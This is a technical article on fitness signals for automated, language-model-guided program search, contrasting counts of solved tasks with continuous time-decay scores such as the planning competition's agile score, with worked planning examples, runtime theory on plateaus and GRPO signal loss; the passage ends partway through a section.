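# Counting solved tasks or scoring them continuously: fitness signals for automated search

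## What does an automated search optimise, and how does that differ from its goal?

An automated search over programs generates many candidates, runs each on test problems, scores the results and builds new candidates from those that scored best. Engineers used the method long before language models could write code. *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites* (Mouret and Clune, 2015) mentions antennas that NASA flew in space and circuit designs good enough to patent. The method is appealing because nobody needs to know how to write an excellent program, as long as a computer can repeatedly compare two programs and pick the better one.

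The search makes that comparison using one or more numbers, called its *fitness signal*, which determine which candidates it keeps and builds on. The fitness signal is rarely identical to what the people running the search want. For example, they may want a scheduling rule that copes with next month's jobs, but they can only score it on last month's. Most fitness signals are *proxies*, measurable quantities that a search optimises in place of the goal and that track the goal only in part.

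### The search loop

Much current work copies AlphaEvolve, a system that Google DeepMind introduced in May 2025, or compares itself with it. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, fit the core of it into six lines of code. One turn of the loop goes like this:

1. The system picks a parent from its store of earlier programs, usually with better odds for higher scores.
2. It puts the parent into a request to a language model, together with a few other good programs and, as a rule, their scores.
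3. The model replies with an edit to the parent's code, and the system applies the edit to get a new candidate.
4. An evaluation program, which the user has to supply, runs the candidate on a set of *training tasks* and returns a score.
5. The system stores the candidate or throws it away, depending on the score.

The search then repeats this cycle until it reaches a time limit, a target score or a maximum number of candidates. *EvoMaestro* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2026) says that all existing systems of this kind follow essentially this cycle.

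Step 3 is the new part. Older evolutionary methods randomly changed one parent (a *mutation*) or combined two (a *crossover*), and a random change to source code usually breaks it. A language model can work from what the parent program does and rewrite one part of it on purpose. Despite the name "training tasks", the model's weights stay fixed, and any progress the search makes is kept in the store of programs.

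Automated search tools are now easy to get. Beyer (2026), in *We're rolling out AlphaEvolve widely to solve Google Cloud customers' hardest problems*, announced in July that any Google Cloud customer could use AlphaEvolve by supplying a baseline algorithm and a goal. OpenEvolve is a similar program that is free and open-source, and researchers outside Google often build on it. Newer designs give the model more freedom. In *AgenticEvolve* (2026), the model is a long-running agent that can test hypotheses in a scratch file before it submits anything. It still works towards a single fitness value and is told that higher is better.

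An evaluation program may measure more than the search uses. The one in *Toward Self-Evolving Geospatial Algorithms* (2026) returns five metrics, including running time, but selection uses only the Rand index, which measures how well two groupings of the same items agree. The other four are only logged. A candidate could therefore become twice as slow without lowering its score, as long as it stayed under the 100-second limit.

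The score affects the search mainly by determining which programs survive and reappear in later requests, and much less as a number for the model to read. Jiang, Ding and Zhu (2026), in *DeltaEvolve*, separated the two effects on five problems, using OpenEvolve to reproduce AlphaEvolve. Hiding the scores while still giving the model the best earlier programs barely changed the results; on a hexagon-packing problem, the final score went from 0.972 to 0.970. Showing the scores but picking the earlier programs at random lowered it to 0.786. The paper reports a single figure per setting, so a difference in the third decimal means little, but random picking did worse on all five problems, which is hard to attribute to luck. If the score matters mainly because it is used to compare programs, then a score that cannot distinguish two candidates gives the search no reason to prefer either.

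### Which candidates compete with each other

A search that always built on its single best program would soon produce little except small variations on it. Many systems therefore keep an archive in the style of MAP-Elites (Mouret and Clune, 2015). The user chooses a few features that describe a candidate, and the method divides the range of each feature into bins to form a grid. Each cell holds the best candidate found so far with those features, and a new candidate competes only with the one already in its cell. In Mouret and Clune's example, the candidates are robot designs scored on speed, with height and weight as the features, so the archive ends up with the fastest tall, heavy robot, the fastest short, light one and so on.

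So the grid determines which scores the search compares. The search can keep a mediocre candidate because no other candidate falls in its cell, and discard the second-best candidate of the whole run because the best one is in the same cell. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) documents an OpenEvolve set-up in which a new program takes an occupied cell only if its score is strictly higher, so a tie leaves the older program in place. OpenEvolve's documentation includes an optional rule under which the new program wins ties.

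Many systems run several such grids, called *islands*, side by side and occasionally copy good programs from one to another.

### A worked case: heuristics for a planner

Gestrin and Seipp (2026) applied this kind of search to automated planning in *LLM-Evolved Domain-Independent Heuristics for Symbolic AI Planning*. Their experiment is convenient to follow closely because they describe each step between the goal and the score.

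A planner is a program that takes a starting situation, a list of possible actions and a goal, and looks for a sequence of actions that leads from the start to the goal. For example, a depot might have two trucks and thirty parcels to deliver. The actions are loading, driving and unloading, and a plan is a sequence of them that gets every parcel to its address. The number of possible situations grows so fast with the number of trucks and parcels that no planner can try them all. Planners therefore rely on a *heuristic*, a function that estimates how far a given situation is from the goal. Gestrin and Seipp's planner uses greedy best-first search, which always continues from the situation with the lowest estimate. This search goes almost directly to the goal if the heuristic is good, but a bad heuristic leads it through unhelpful situations until it runs out of time or memory.

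The planner searches for plans, and an outer evolutionary search looks for heuristics that make the planner better at finding plans. Gestrin and Seipp wanted heuristics that work on any planning task, not only within one *domain* (a family of tasks with a common structure, such as all parcel-delivery tasks).

They started the evolution from one of two existing heuristics:

- **Blind** returns zero at the goal and the cost of the cheapest action everywhere else. All other situations look equally far away, so it offers no guidance, but it takes almost no time to compute.
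- **FF**, which Jörg Hoffmann and Bernhard Nebel published in 2001, solves a simplified version of the task in which nothing that has become true ever stops being true. A truck that drives from the depot to a customer then counts as being in both places. The cost of the simplified plan is the estimate. It gives strong guidance and takes longer to compute.

Throughout the field, a better-informed heuristic lets the planner evaluate fewer situations but usually takes longer on each. Gestrin and Seipp based the axes of their grid on this trade-off. One axis is the number of evaluations a heuristic needs compared with FF, and the other is the number it completes per second. Each axis has four bins and there are three islands, so there are at most 48 cells. Heuristics compete on score only with others that behave similarly, so a slow, well-informed heuristic and a fast, crude one can both stay.

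Each run lasted 320 iterations, with three language models alternating at random. Unlike many such systems, this one draws parents from an island's archive with equal odds, whatever their scores. The score still determines which program holds each cell, which three programs the model is shown as the island's best, and which programs migrate.

### From usefulness to a score

Two intermediate measures lie between Gestrin and Seipp's goal and the number their search maximised. Both are *success counts*, which give the number of tasks a candidate solves within the time limit. Planning researchers call this coverage.

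| Quantity | What it is in the planning experiment | When it becomes known |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness in practice | Plans for people's own tasks, soon enough to be of use | After release, if at all |
| Held-out success count | Solved tasks out of 720, from eight domains, with 30 minutes for each | After the search |
| Training success count | Solved tasks out of 100, from ten domains, with 30 seconds to about three minutes for each | For every candidate |
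| Fitness signal | A blend of the training count and solving speed | For every candidate |

*Held-out tasks* are tasks that the search never uses, so success on them is evidence about tasks nobody has tried yet. Gestrin and Seipp took theirs from the 2023 International Planning Competition, leaving out two domains that also occur in training. The best evolved heuristic solved more of these held-out tasks than any of the 19 existing heuristics it was compared with. This is good but indirect evidence of usefulness. A success count does not measure plan quality. Gestrin and Seipp also ran each heuristic alone in a plain greedy search to isolate its effect, whereas the strongest planners combine several heuristics with more elaborate search methods.

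Scoring candidates directly on the held-out tasks would bring the search closer to its goal, but it could take up to 360 hours of computing per candidate. It would also spoil those tasks as a check, because success on tasks used for selection doesn't show how a candidate will do on unseen ones. The search therefore uses separate training tasks, which differ from the held-out ones in more than their domains. The time limit on each training task is 30 seconds or 1.3 times what FF needs, whichever is longer, which is roughly 190 seconds for the hardest task. A heuristic that needs long preparation and only solves tasks after ten minutes would fail in training but might do well on the held-out set. To save time, Gestrin and Seipp also abandon a domain at a candidate's first failure and count the domain's remaining tasks as failures, so a candidate that fails the fourth task gets no credit for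 the fifth, even if it could have solved it.

The gap between what a search optimises and its goal can be large. Poudel and colleagues evolved rules for discarding part of a language model's working memory while it handles a long text. One version did well during the search, which discarded 12 percent of the memory. When 83 percent was discarded, it scored about 40 points below hand-designed rules.

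Gestrin and Seipp took only the last step, from the training count to the fitness signal, on purpose. They judged the count too coarse to guide the evolution and mixed in a score for solving speed, so a candidate can now score higher without solving any additional tasks. The signal also depends on factors unrelated to the heuristic. When some late iterations had to run on busier machines, their scores dropped. The instructions to the language models include both the goal and the fitness signal. They open with the aim of beating state-of-the-art planning heuristics and end by asking for changes that "will improve its FITNESS SCORE".

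Some searches have a much shorter chain. If a mathematician wants the largest possible graph with a certain property, the evaluation program can check the property and return the size of the graph, so the score is the goal. Even in mathematics, though, people add other measures to the score. AlphaEvolve's best-known result is a way to multiply two 4×4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, where the previous method needed 49. The goal is to minimise a whole number, the count of multiplications. Novikov and colleagues scored each program on the lowest count it reached and on the share of its random starts that reached it, so a program could score better than another with the same lowest count.

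### What "gradient" means for programs

Gestrin and Seipp use the term "gradient" figuratively when they explain their choice by writing that "the gradient flattens" between one newly solved task and the next. The gradient of a function gives the direction in which it rises fastest. Jiang and colleagues use the textbook case of least squares, where the aim is to find the list of numbers *x* that minimises ‖*Ax* − *b*‖². The gradient is 2*A*ᵀ(*Ax* − *b*), and it shows whether to raise or lower each number in *x* and how strongly the error responds. A program has no such derivative, because code cannot vary by arbitrarily small amounts. The evaluation returns only a score, such as 0.65, which does not show which line to edit.

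In this loose sense, a fitness signal has a gradient if small improvements to a candidate raise its score. Suppose a heuristic solves 60 of the 100 training tasks, and an edit makes it ten percent faster on each of those 60 but doesn't enable it to solve any others. A score that depends on solving time goes up, while the success count stays at 60. A search that starts from FF could not improve the success count at all, because the time limits are long enough for FF to solve all 100 tasks.

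## Why does a count of solved tasks give a search so little direction?

A success count adds up one yes-or-no result per task. A task adds 1 if the time *t* a candidate needs to solve it is within the time limit *T*, and 0 otherwise, so its contribution is a step function of *t*. With a limit of 300 seconds, a candidate gains nothing by solving a task in 20 seconds instead of 200, or by cutting another from 2,000 seconds to 400. It gains a point only when an improvement brings a task's time within the limit.

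### How many tasks a small speed-up gains

Suppose an edit cuts a candidate's solving time by a small fraction δ on every task. The candidate then also solves the tasks that used to take between the time limit *T* and *T*/(1 − δ). On a logarithmic scale, that interval is −ln(1 − δ) wide, or about δ. If *f* is the density of log-runtimes at the limit, meaning the share of tasks per unit of ln *t*, the interval contains about *N*·*f*·δ of the *N* tasks, and the count rises by that much on average.

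For example, if solving times are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000 seconds, *f* is 1/ln 10,000 ≈ 0.109 wherever in that range the limit lies. A 5 percent speed-up then gains, on average, 100 × 0.109 × 0.05 ≈ 0.54 tasks in a set of 100, and 0.054 in a set of 10. If the tasks fall at random within the range, the count stays the same after such a speed-up about 58 percent of the time with 100 tasks and about 95 percent of the time with 10. If the 10 tasks are instead evenly spaced on that scale, each takes about 2.5 times as long as the one before, so a candidate that has only just solved one may need to become 2.5 times faster before its count rises again.

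The even spread in the logarithm is a simplification, but a reasonable one for planning, where difficulty tends to grow exponentially with task size. One of the heuristics that Gestrin and Seipp evolved from FF is a real example of a pure speed-up. It returns the same estimates as FF but computes them faster, partly by stopping one calculation as soon as it has reached all the goals. It solved 352 of the 720 held-out tasks, while FF solved 350. It timed out on nine fewer tasks than FF but ran out of memory on seven more.

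Counts do respond to large improvements. A much better-informed heuristic can cut the time to solve a task from days to seconds, and then it doesn't matter that the score moves in steps. But most of the smaller edits that might lead to such a heuristic don't change the count.

### When a candidate solves every task, or none

A count also has a maximum, and a search that starts from FF begins there, because FF already solves all 100 training tasks. Going by the FF times that Gestrin and Seipp list, the time limit for 38 of the tasks is 1.3 times what FF needs. The other 62 have a 30-second limit, which leaves at least as much slack. A version of FF that was 29 percent slower on every task would therefore still score 100, the same as a version ten times faster. A version slightly more than 30 percent slower would lose about 38 tasks at once.

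At the other end of the scale, the candidates solve nothing. *On the Impact of the Cutoff Time on the Performance of Algorithm Configurators* (Hall, Oliveto and Sudholt, 2019) proves results about this case for an automatic tuner, a program that searches for good settings of another program. The tuner chooses how many bits a simple search should flip at each step. One version compares average solving times, counting each unfinished run as the time limit multiplied by a penalty (*penalised average runtime*, or PAR). The other compares the best solutions that the runs reached before the limit.

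On a problem with *n* bits where each correct bit adds to the score, the time-based tuner returns a random setting if each run is limited to fewer than (*n* ln *n*)/2 steps. Practically no run finishes within that limit under any setting, so every setting gets the same penalty. The tuner that compares partial solutions finds the best setting, which is to flip one bit at a time, with any limit above 4*n* steps. For large *n*, this is lower than the limit the time-based tuner needs. With much shorter limits, it selects settings that flip more bits, which suit short runs but not long ones.

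A score based on solving time can distinguish between candidates when they all solve a task, but not when none of them does, because there are no solving times to compare. In that case, the search needs some measure of partial progress, or easier tasks.

### What theory says about searching on a plateau

Neighbouring candidates with the same score form a *plateau*, and the score gives a search no direction inside it. Mathematicians have worked out how much plateaus slow a very simple search, the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm. It keeps one string of *n* bits. At each step it copies the string, flips each bit of the copy with probability 1/*n*, and replaces the original with the copy if the copy scores at least as well. The goal is to find one particular string, and the number of steps needed depends heavily on the scores given to the other strings.

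If the score is the number of correct bits, the search needs about *e*·*n*·ln *n* steps, according to *Probabilistic analysis of the (1+1)-evolutionary algorithm* (2014). Nearly every string has a slightly better neighbour, and the search only has to find it.

If only the complete solution scores, a search that flips each of n bits with probability 1/n needs about 1.58 · 2ⁿ steps. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (2020) credits this result to Garnier, Kallel and Schoenauer. Guessing whole strings at random takes only 2ⁿ tries on average. The search needs more steps because no bit flips in roughly 37 percent of them.

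A success count usually lies between these extremes. It rises with some partial progress, but the next rise may require several changes at once. *Better Runtime Guarantees Via Stochastic Domination* (2018) gives the chance of making *k* specific changes in one step as *n*⁻ᵏ(1 − 1/*n*)ⁿ⁻ᵏ, where each of *n* bits flips with probability 1/*n*. The first factor is the chance that all *k* wrong bits flip, and the second is the chance that the others stay unchanged. The second factor is never much below 1/*e*, so the expected wait is on the order of *n*ᵏ steps.

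| What raises the score | Expected steps | For *n* = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Each correct bit | about *e*·*n*·ln *n* | about 1,250 |
| Each correct bit before the first wrong one | order *n*² | order 10,000 |
| Three correct changes in one step | about *e*·*n*³ | about 2.7 million |
| Only the complete solution | about 1.58 · 2ⁿ | about 2 × 10³⁰ |

*Agentic Algorithm Design* (2026) gives the order of growth for the second row, which resembles the count within one domain of the planning experiment. Gestrin and Seipp abandon a domain at the first unsolved task, so that count is the number of tasks solved before it.

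Search effort grows quickly with the number of changes that must be combined before the score moves, and this pattern carries over to real searches. The last column is not a forecast for a real search, because programs are not bit strings and language models do not edit them by flipping characters at random.

### How flat real scores are

Google Cloud warns AlphaEvolve users that yes-or-no scores create "massive performance plateaus", but gives no measurements. The best measurements come from software testing, where tools search for inputs that make a program execute each part of its code. Every condition has two outcomes, called *branches*, and the tool tries to reach both. For a condition such as *x* = 42, it can use the distance |*x* − 42| as a score, which falls as *x* gets closer to 42. A condition that only checks whether a flag is true has no such distance.

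Sahin, Zhang and Arcuri (2025), in *Causes and Effects of Fitness Landscapes in System Test Generation*, measured how often such scores change in 23 web services totalling 471,010 lines of code. They started from a random test, mutated it 1,000 times without selection and recorded the score for every branch after each mutation. They repeated this walk 30 times per service. Their main measure of flatness is the longest stretch without a change in score, as a share of the walk.

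Averaged over the services, that flat stretch took up 82 percent of the walk. The figure was 98 percent for the 4,437 hard branches, which a guided search and a random one each covered in fewer than half of their runs, and 65 percent for the 1,429 easy branches. The correlation between flatness and success was −0.58. Part of this correlation is automatic, because the score of a branch that depends on a flag changes only when a test covers the branch. A branch that tests seldom cover will therefore have a flat record, whatever makes it hard to cover. Branches with more ups and downs in their scores were easier to cover. Ruggedness normally hinders a search, which can get stuck on a small peak, but here a complete lack of change was apparently the bigger problem.

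Sahin and colleagues trace most of the plateaus to yes-or-no flags and to *null checks*, which test whether a value exists. Their counts support this, though the evidence for flags is weaker than it looks from the raw totals. The type of condition that includes flags accounts for 1,032 of the 2,008 branches that tests reached but never covered, but it is also by far the most common type. Tests never covered 19 percent of its branches, compared with 33 percent for null checks and 14 percent for comparisons between two integers, the only type with a clear gradient. Some of the null checks are probably impossible to trigger from outside the service, and no score would help with those.

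The flatness also depends on the mutations. In an earlier study of tests for individual functions, which Sahin and colleagues replicated, the longest flat stretch for hard branches was only 52 percent. A tool that tests a whole web service has to send its data through the public interface, so its mutations affect the target condition less directly.

### Why a group of equal answers teaches a model nothing

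The same problem occurs in reinforcement learning, where the score is used to change a language model's weights instead of selecting programs from a store. A common method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several answers to one prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average. Training makes the answers above the average more likely and those below it less likely. If all the answers fail, or all succeed, every reward equals the average and the group contributes nothing to learning, apart from a separate term in many set-ups that keeps the model close to its starting point.

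*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that, for yes-or-no rewards, the size of the update is exactly proportional to √(*k*(*G* − *k*))/*G*, where *k* is the number of correct answers in a group of *G*. In a group of eight, this expression equals 0 for no correct answers, 0.33 for one, 0.5 for four and 0 for eight.

If the model answers correctly with probability *p*, a group of *G* answers is useless, meaning all right or all wrong, with probability *p*ᴳ + (1 − *p*)ᴳ. For groups of eight, most are useless when the success rate is below about 8 percent. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) gives an example with a small model and school mathematics problems. With the first prompt, the model was right 0.08 percent of the time, so a group of eight would fail completely with probability 0.994, and a planned run of 6,400 groups would have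 produced only about 40 informative ones. A prompt with three worked examples raised the success rate to 18.3 percent, at which 80 percent of groups are informative.

A model can also fall into this region during training. In *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), one model's success rate dropped to 2 percent. At that rate, 85 percent of groups of eight carry no signal, so there was little left to help the model recover. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) seems to describe the same problem at the ceiling. A model learned nothing from a GRPO run on 30 prompts but did learn from one on 1,000. The paper attributes the failure to the model soon giving eight equally good responses to most of the 30 prompts. This is plausible, but the paper does not report how many groups had equal rewards.

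*EP-GRPO* (2026) describes several ways around the problem. Some methods detect groups with equal rewards and sample new ones, while others build a substitute signal from the model's uncertainty about each word. Resampling takes extra computing and works only if the model succeeds at least occasionally.

Yuan, Zhou and Tang (2026), in *From Search to Signal*, studied a system that combines this kind of training with evolutionary search. A language model writes heuristics for problems such as routing delivery vehicles, the search stores some of them, and GRPO trains the model during the search. Each run has 500 groups of four programs. Yuan and colleagues recalculated the rewards from the records of 28 runs on four problems, applying different rules to the same programs. A reward that only checked whether a program ran and returned a valid score left 64 to 72 percent of groups without a signal,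 depending on the problem. A graded reward, which compares a program's performance with that of the best parent in the prompt, left only 5 to 14 percent without one. The gap is not purely an effect of coarseness, because the two rewards also measure different things, and a program can run without performing well.

Yuan and colleagues also looked for long periods without progress on one of the problems, packing items into bins. In six of seven runs, the best score stayed the same for at least 100 groups in a row, a fifth of the run. They call these periods plateaus too, but these differ from sets of candidates with equal scores. Only 12 percent of the groups in these periods had equal rewards, so the scores usually still distinguished better programs from worse ones even though the best score had stopped improving.

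Programs can also tie on a fine-grained score. Yuan and colleagues gave trained models a fixed set of prompts for the travelling salesman problem, where the score is the length of a tour. For models trained with the graded reward, 85 percent of the working programs had the same score as the best parent to within 10⁻⁷. If an edit does not change what a program does, both versions will score the same on any measure of performance.

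### Can a search drift off a plateau?

However, a plateau need not stop a search. If the search accepts candidates with the same score as the current ones, it can keep moving through different programs, which biologists call *neutral drift*. A drifting population spreads out over many programs, and one of them may be a single edit away from something better.

Whether a search can drift depends on its rule for ties. The basic hill climber in *SHIFT* (Han, Sim and colleagues, 2026) stops when no neighbour is strictly better. An OpenEvolve archive that keeps the older program when scores tie prevents drift within a cell, although a tied program can still survive if its features place it in another cell. Yuan and colleagues used a search that rejects any program with the same score as a stored one. If the score were the number of tasks solved out of 100, that archive could hold at most 101 programs,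 one for each possible score.

Antipov and Doerr (2018), in *Precise Runtime Analysis for Plateaus*, calculated how much drift helps a search. In their problem, the solution is a string of *n* bits, and each correct bit raises the score until the search is within *k* bits of the solution. All the strings from there on have the same score, except the solution itself. A search that accepts ties drifts at random across this plateau and needs about *n*ᵏ/(*k*!·*P*) steps, where *P* is the chance that a mutation flips between 1 and *k* bits. A search that rejects ties would typically stop at the edge of the plateau until all *k* wrong bits flip at once, which takes about *e*·*n*ᵏ steps. For *n* = 100 and *k* = 3, drift reduces the expected time from about 2.7 million steps to about 270,000.

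A tenfold speedup is substantial, but the time still grows as *n*ᵏ. Changing the size of the mutations helps very little, because it affects only *P*, which cannot exceed 1. (Drift matters far more on the problem where only the complete solution scores. Without it, the search would have to correct every wrong bit of its random starting string, usually about half of them, in a single step.) Drift therefore suits searches that can run a very large number of quick evaluations. Gestrin and Seipp's runs had only 320 iterations, each of which could involve running a planner on up to 100 tasks.

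The web-service measurements support the same conclusion. There were 116 branches that a random walk, which mutates without selection, covered in at least half of its runs and guided search did not, but the reverse was true of 1,047 branches. Guided search also executed 47 percent of the code on average, compared with 31 percent for the random walk, even though the random walk sent more requests.

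### Can a language model leap across one?

The theory assumes blind mutation, but a language model can identify twenty lines that belong together and change them in one edit, in which case the factor *n*ᵏ no longer applies. This objection is stronger than the one about drift. Larger random mutations do not have the same effect. *Runtime Analysis of a Heavy-Tailed (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm on Jump Functions* (2020) notes that, on problems where *k* bits must change at once, they reduce the runtime by a factor that depends on *k*, but the runtime still grows as *n*ᵏ.

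The best heuristic in Gestrin and Seipp's experiment was a variant of FF, but it came from a run that started with the blind heuristic, and the models were not shown any FF code. Three of the nine runs that started from blind also ended with higher training scores than any of the nine that started from FF. A search can evidently get far from a poor starting point in 320 iterations.

However, Gestrin and Seipp conclude that the models had memorised the widely used FF heuristic, and a model can jump to an algorithm it knows more easily than to a new one. Two of the other heuristics they highlight have designs they believe are new, so the models were not limited to recall. But these runs used the blended fitness signal, so they don't show that a model could have made the same progress with a count alone. Letting the models reason for longer mainly reduced the number of broken programs and hardly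 changed the scores of the working ones.

Even a search that improves in large steps has to choose which programs to build on. Gestrin and Seipp count 103 contributions by the models in the ancestry of their final-best heuristics, about six for each of the 18 runs. These steps were few and large, but the intermediate programs had to stay in the archive long enough to become parents. A language model also wrote the edits in Jiang and colleagues' experiment, and picking earlier programs at random still made the results worse. A better model needs fewer steps, but if a count is the only signal, it may be unable to tell which of several tied programs is the most promising to build on next.

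## How does a time-decay score work?

A *time-decay score* gives each solved task a value that is highest for an immediate solution and falls to zero at the time limit. Gestrin and Seipp took theirs from planning competitions, where it is called the *agile score*. A candidate that needs *t* seconds for a task with a limit of *T* seconds earns

- 1 if *t* ≤ 1,
- 1 − log(*t*)/log(*T*) if 1 < *t* ≤ *T*,
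- 0 if it has no solution by then.

The base of the logarithm makes no difference, because it cancels out in the ratio.

Halving the solving time adds ln 2/ln *T* to a task's score, where *T* is the time limit in seconds, as long as the new time is at least one second. With a 300-second limit, that is 0.122, whether the time falls from 200 seconds to 100 or from 4 to 2. Under the same one-second condition, cutting the time by only ten percent adds 0.031 per task with a 30-second limit.

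| Solving time | Score with *T* = 30 | Score with *T* = 300 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 second or less | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 2 seconds | 0.80 | 0.88 |
| 5 seconds | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| 10 seconds | 0.32 | 0.60 |
| 30 seconds | 0.00 | 0.40 |
| 60 seconds | 0 | 0.28 |
| 150 seconds | 0 | 0.12 |
| 300 seconds | 0 | 0.00 |

### Where the formula comes from

In the 2008 International Planning Competition, planners had 30 minutes for each problem and earned nothing extra for finishing early. The 2014 competition added an "agile" track with a five-minute limit, in which only speed counted. *What You Always Wanted to Know about the Deterministic Part of IPC* (Vallati, Chrpa and McCluskey, 2018) explains that the organisers wanted to encourage planners for applications that need a plan as soon as possible.

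The first agile formula was 1/(1 + log₁₀(*t*/*t**)), where *t* is the planner's solving time and *t** is the fastest planner's time on that task. A planner that took ten times as long as the fastest scored 1/2, and one that took a hundred times as long scored 1/3. The plain ratio that the competition used to score plan costs would have given them 0.1 and 0.01. Solving times vary so much that most scores under that ratio would have been close to zero, and planners that solved many tasks without being the fastest would have done badly. The organisers therefore used a logarithm, an idea they took from the learning part of the 2011 competition.

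This formula was flawed because a third planner could change which of two others ranked higher, as Seipp points out in *Planner Metrics Should Satisfy Independence of Irrelevant Alternatives*. Suppose planner A solves two tasks in 10 and 200 seconds, while planner B solves the same tasks in 100 and 10 seconds. B wins by 1.50 to 1.43. If a third planner then fails on the first task and solves the second in one second, A beats B by 1.30 to 1.00, even though their own times haven't changed.

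In 2018 the competition switched to the current formula, which measures every planner against fixed times of 1 and 300 seconds. Fixed times also suit an evolutionary search better, because under the 2014 formula a candidate that set a new record on a task would change the scores of all the stored programs that had solved that task.

Coles, Coles and colleagues (2019) note in *An Overview of the International Planning Competition* that the 2018 formula puts more emphasis on very short times, and that the agile track leaves less room for preprocessing. Their results show how much a ranking can depend on the rules. The planner BFWS-Pref had the highest agile score, but on the same tasks it came eighth in the track that allowed 30 minutes and rewarded low-cost plans.

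The formula has hardly changed since. The 2023 competition kept the 2018 rules (Fišer and Pommerening, 2023, *International Planning Competition 2023 Classical Tracks*). *Planning as Goal Recognition* (2026) reports agile scores with the same thresholds of 1 and 300 seconds. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Classical Planning with LLM-Generated Heuristics*, used agile scores to choose between heuristics that solved the same number of training tasks.

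### A worked case: ten training tasks

Gestrin and Seipp changed only the time limit, *T*. Instead of 300 seconds for every task, they used 1.3 times FF's time on that task, with a minimum of 30 seconds. One of their ten training domains is "tpp", in which trucks buy goods at several markets and bring them to a depot. The table uses the FF times they list for its ten tasks. The last column is for a hypothetical heuristic that is twice as fast as FF on every task and has the same limits.

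| FF's time (s) | Limit (s) | FF's score | Score at twice the speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 30 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.12 | 30 | 0.97 | 1.00 |
| 2.11 | 30 | 0.78 | 0.98 |
| 5.29 | 30 | 0.51 | 0.71 |
| 8.76 | 30 | 0.36 | 0.57 |
| 12.69 | 30 | 0.25 | 0.46 |
| 35.23 | 45.8 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| 46.52 | 60.5 | 0.06 | 0.23 |
| 60.40 | 78.5 | 0.06 | 0.22 |
| 109.70 | 142.6 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| **Average** | | **0.41** | **0.56** |

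Both heuristics solve all ten tasks, but the agile score puts the faster one well ahead.

The table also shows that late solutions earn little. The four hardest tasks contribute only 0.25 of FF's 4.12 points. If FF failed all four, halving its time on one of the middle tasks would add 0.20 points and nearly make up for the loss. If it failed the fourth task in the domain, it would lose a third of its points, because the evaluation of the domain would stop there.

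### Other shapes of decay

A score can fall with time in many ways, and the shape of the decline determines which tasks are most worth speeding up. The table shows the score gained by halving the solving time on a quick, a medium and a slow task, with a 300-second limit.

| Score | From 2 s to 1 s | From 20 s to 10 s | From 200 s to 100 s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agile | 0.122 | 0.122 | 0.122 |
| Linear, 1 − *t*/*T* | 0.003 | 0.033 | 0.333 |
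| 1/(1 + *t*) | 0.167 | 0.043 | 0.005 |

Linear decay gives equal credit for each second saved on any task, so most of the possible gain comes from the slowest solved tasks. A candidate could become twice as slow on dozens of quick tasks and still score higher by getting faster on one slow task. With 1/(1 + *t*), speed matters mainly on quick tasks, because a task loses most of its score in the first few seconds and one that takes minutes scores barely more than an unsolved task.

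Another option is to divide a reference program's time by the candidate's time. Luo, Wen and colleagues (2026) score solver settings this way in *Beyond the Black Box*. Their language-model agent tunes a solver for mixed-integer programs, optimisation problems where some variables must be whole numbers. A setting that halves the default solving time scores 2. This works well for them because they tune the solver separately for each problem. Averaging such ratios over many tasks would be risky, since the ratio has no upper limit. Going from 10 to 20 times the reference speed adds ten points, while going from equal to double speed adds one, so a search would gain most by further speeding up the tasks where it is already furthest ahead. Averaging the logarithms of the ratios avoids this because every halving of the time then counts the same, as in the agile score.

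### Decay curves as preferences

The right shape depends on how much a late answer is worth to the person waiting for it. Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden (2022), in *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions*, give this idea a mathematical basis using six assumptions about how someone chooses between algorithms with different distributions of solving times. Four closely follow the standard theory of decisions under risk, for example that someone who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The other two are that an earlier answer is never worse than a later one, and that solving a task is better than failing to.

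Anyone who accepts all six must rank algorithms by the average of some function of solving time. When the time limit is known, this function is 1 for an immediate answer, never increases as solving time grows, stays above zero before the limit and is zero from the limit onward. Only one such function fits each person's preferences, apart from changes of scale.

The function's value at *t* is also the probability *p* that makes a person indifferent between two offers: an answer for certain after *t* seconds, or a gamble that gives an immediate answer with probability *p* and otherwise no answer at all. With a limit of 300 seconds, the agile score of a solution found after 17 seconds is 0.5. Somebody whose preferences match the score would therefore be just as happy with a coin toss between an immediate plan and no plan. Most people who need a plan would surely rather wait the 17 seconds, which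 suggests that the agile score alone puts too little value on solving the task.

Graham and colleagues' treatment of uncertain deadlines makes the score look more reasonable. Suppose a solution is worth the same at any time before a deadline, but nobody knows when the deadline will be. A solution at time *t* is then worth the probability that the deadline has not yet passed. If the deadline is certain, this gives the success count. If the deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment up to *T*, the value decays linearly. If people know only the average deadline, Graham and colleagues recommend exponential decay, because it assumes the least beyond that average.

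They do not discuss the agile score, but the same reasoning applies to it. The score corresponds to a deadline that is equally likely to fall within any doubling of time between one second and *T*. For example, the deadline is as likely to fall between 2 and 4 seconds as between 100 and 200. If all tasks have the same limit, a candidate's average agile score is therefore its success rate averaged over deadlines distributed this way.

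Graham and colleagues tested how much the choice of curve matters, using recorded runs of 972 settings of MiniSat, a solver for logic problems, on 20,118 tasks. They picked the best setting under each of four curves and then measured its value under the other three. The curves fell into two pairs. A setting chosen under one curve kept at least 97 percent of the achievable value under the other curve in its pair, but only 63 to 86 percent under the curves in the other pair. So the choice among similar curves may matter little, but a curve of the wrong kind can lose a third of the value. These figures come from choosing among finished runs. In a search, the curve also affects which candidates are generated.

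Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) acknowledge in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* that users may not know their own curve. The researchers tuned four logic solvers with a curve that, like the agile score, is 1 up to one threshold and 0 beyond a later one. Their tuner guarantees how close its result is to the best setting it sampled, and it performed about as well as SMAC, a widely used tuner that offers no guarantee.

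### Where the score stays flat

The agile score is flat for solutions within one second and for unsolved tasks.

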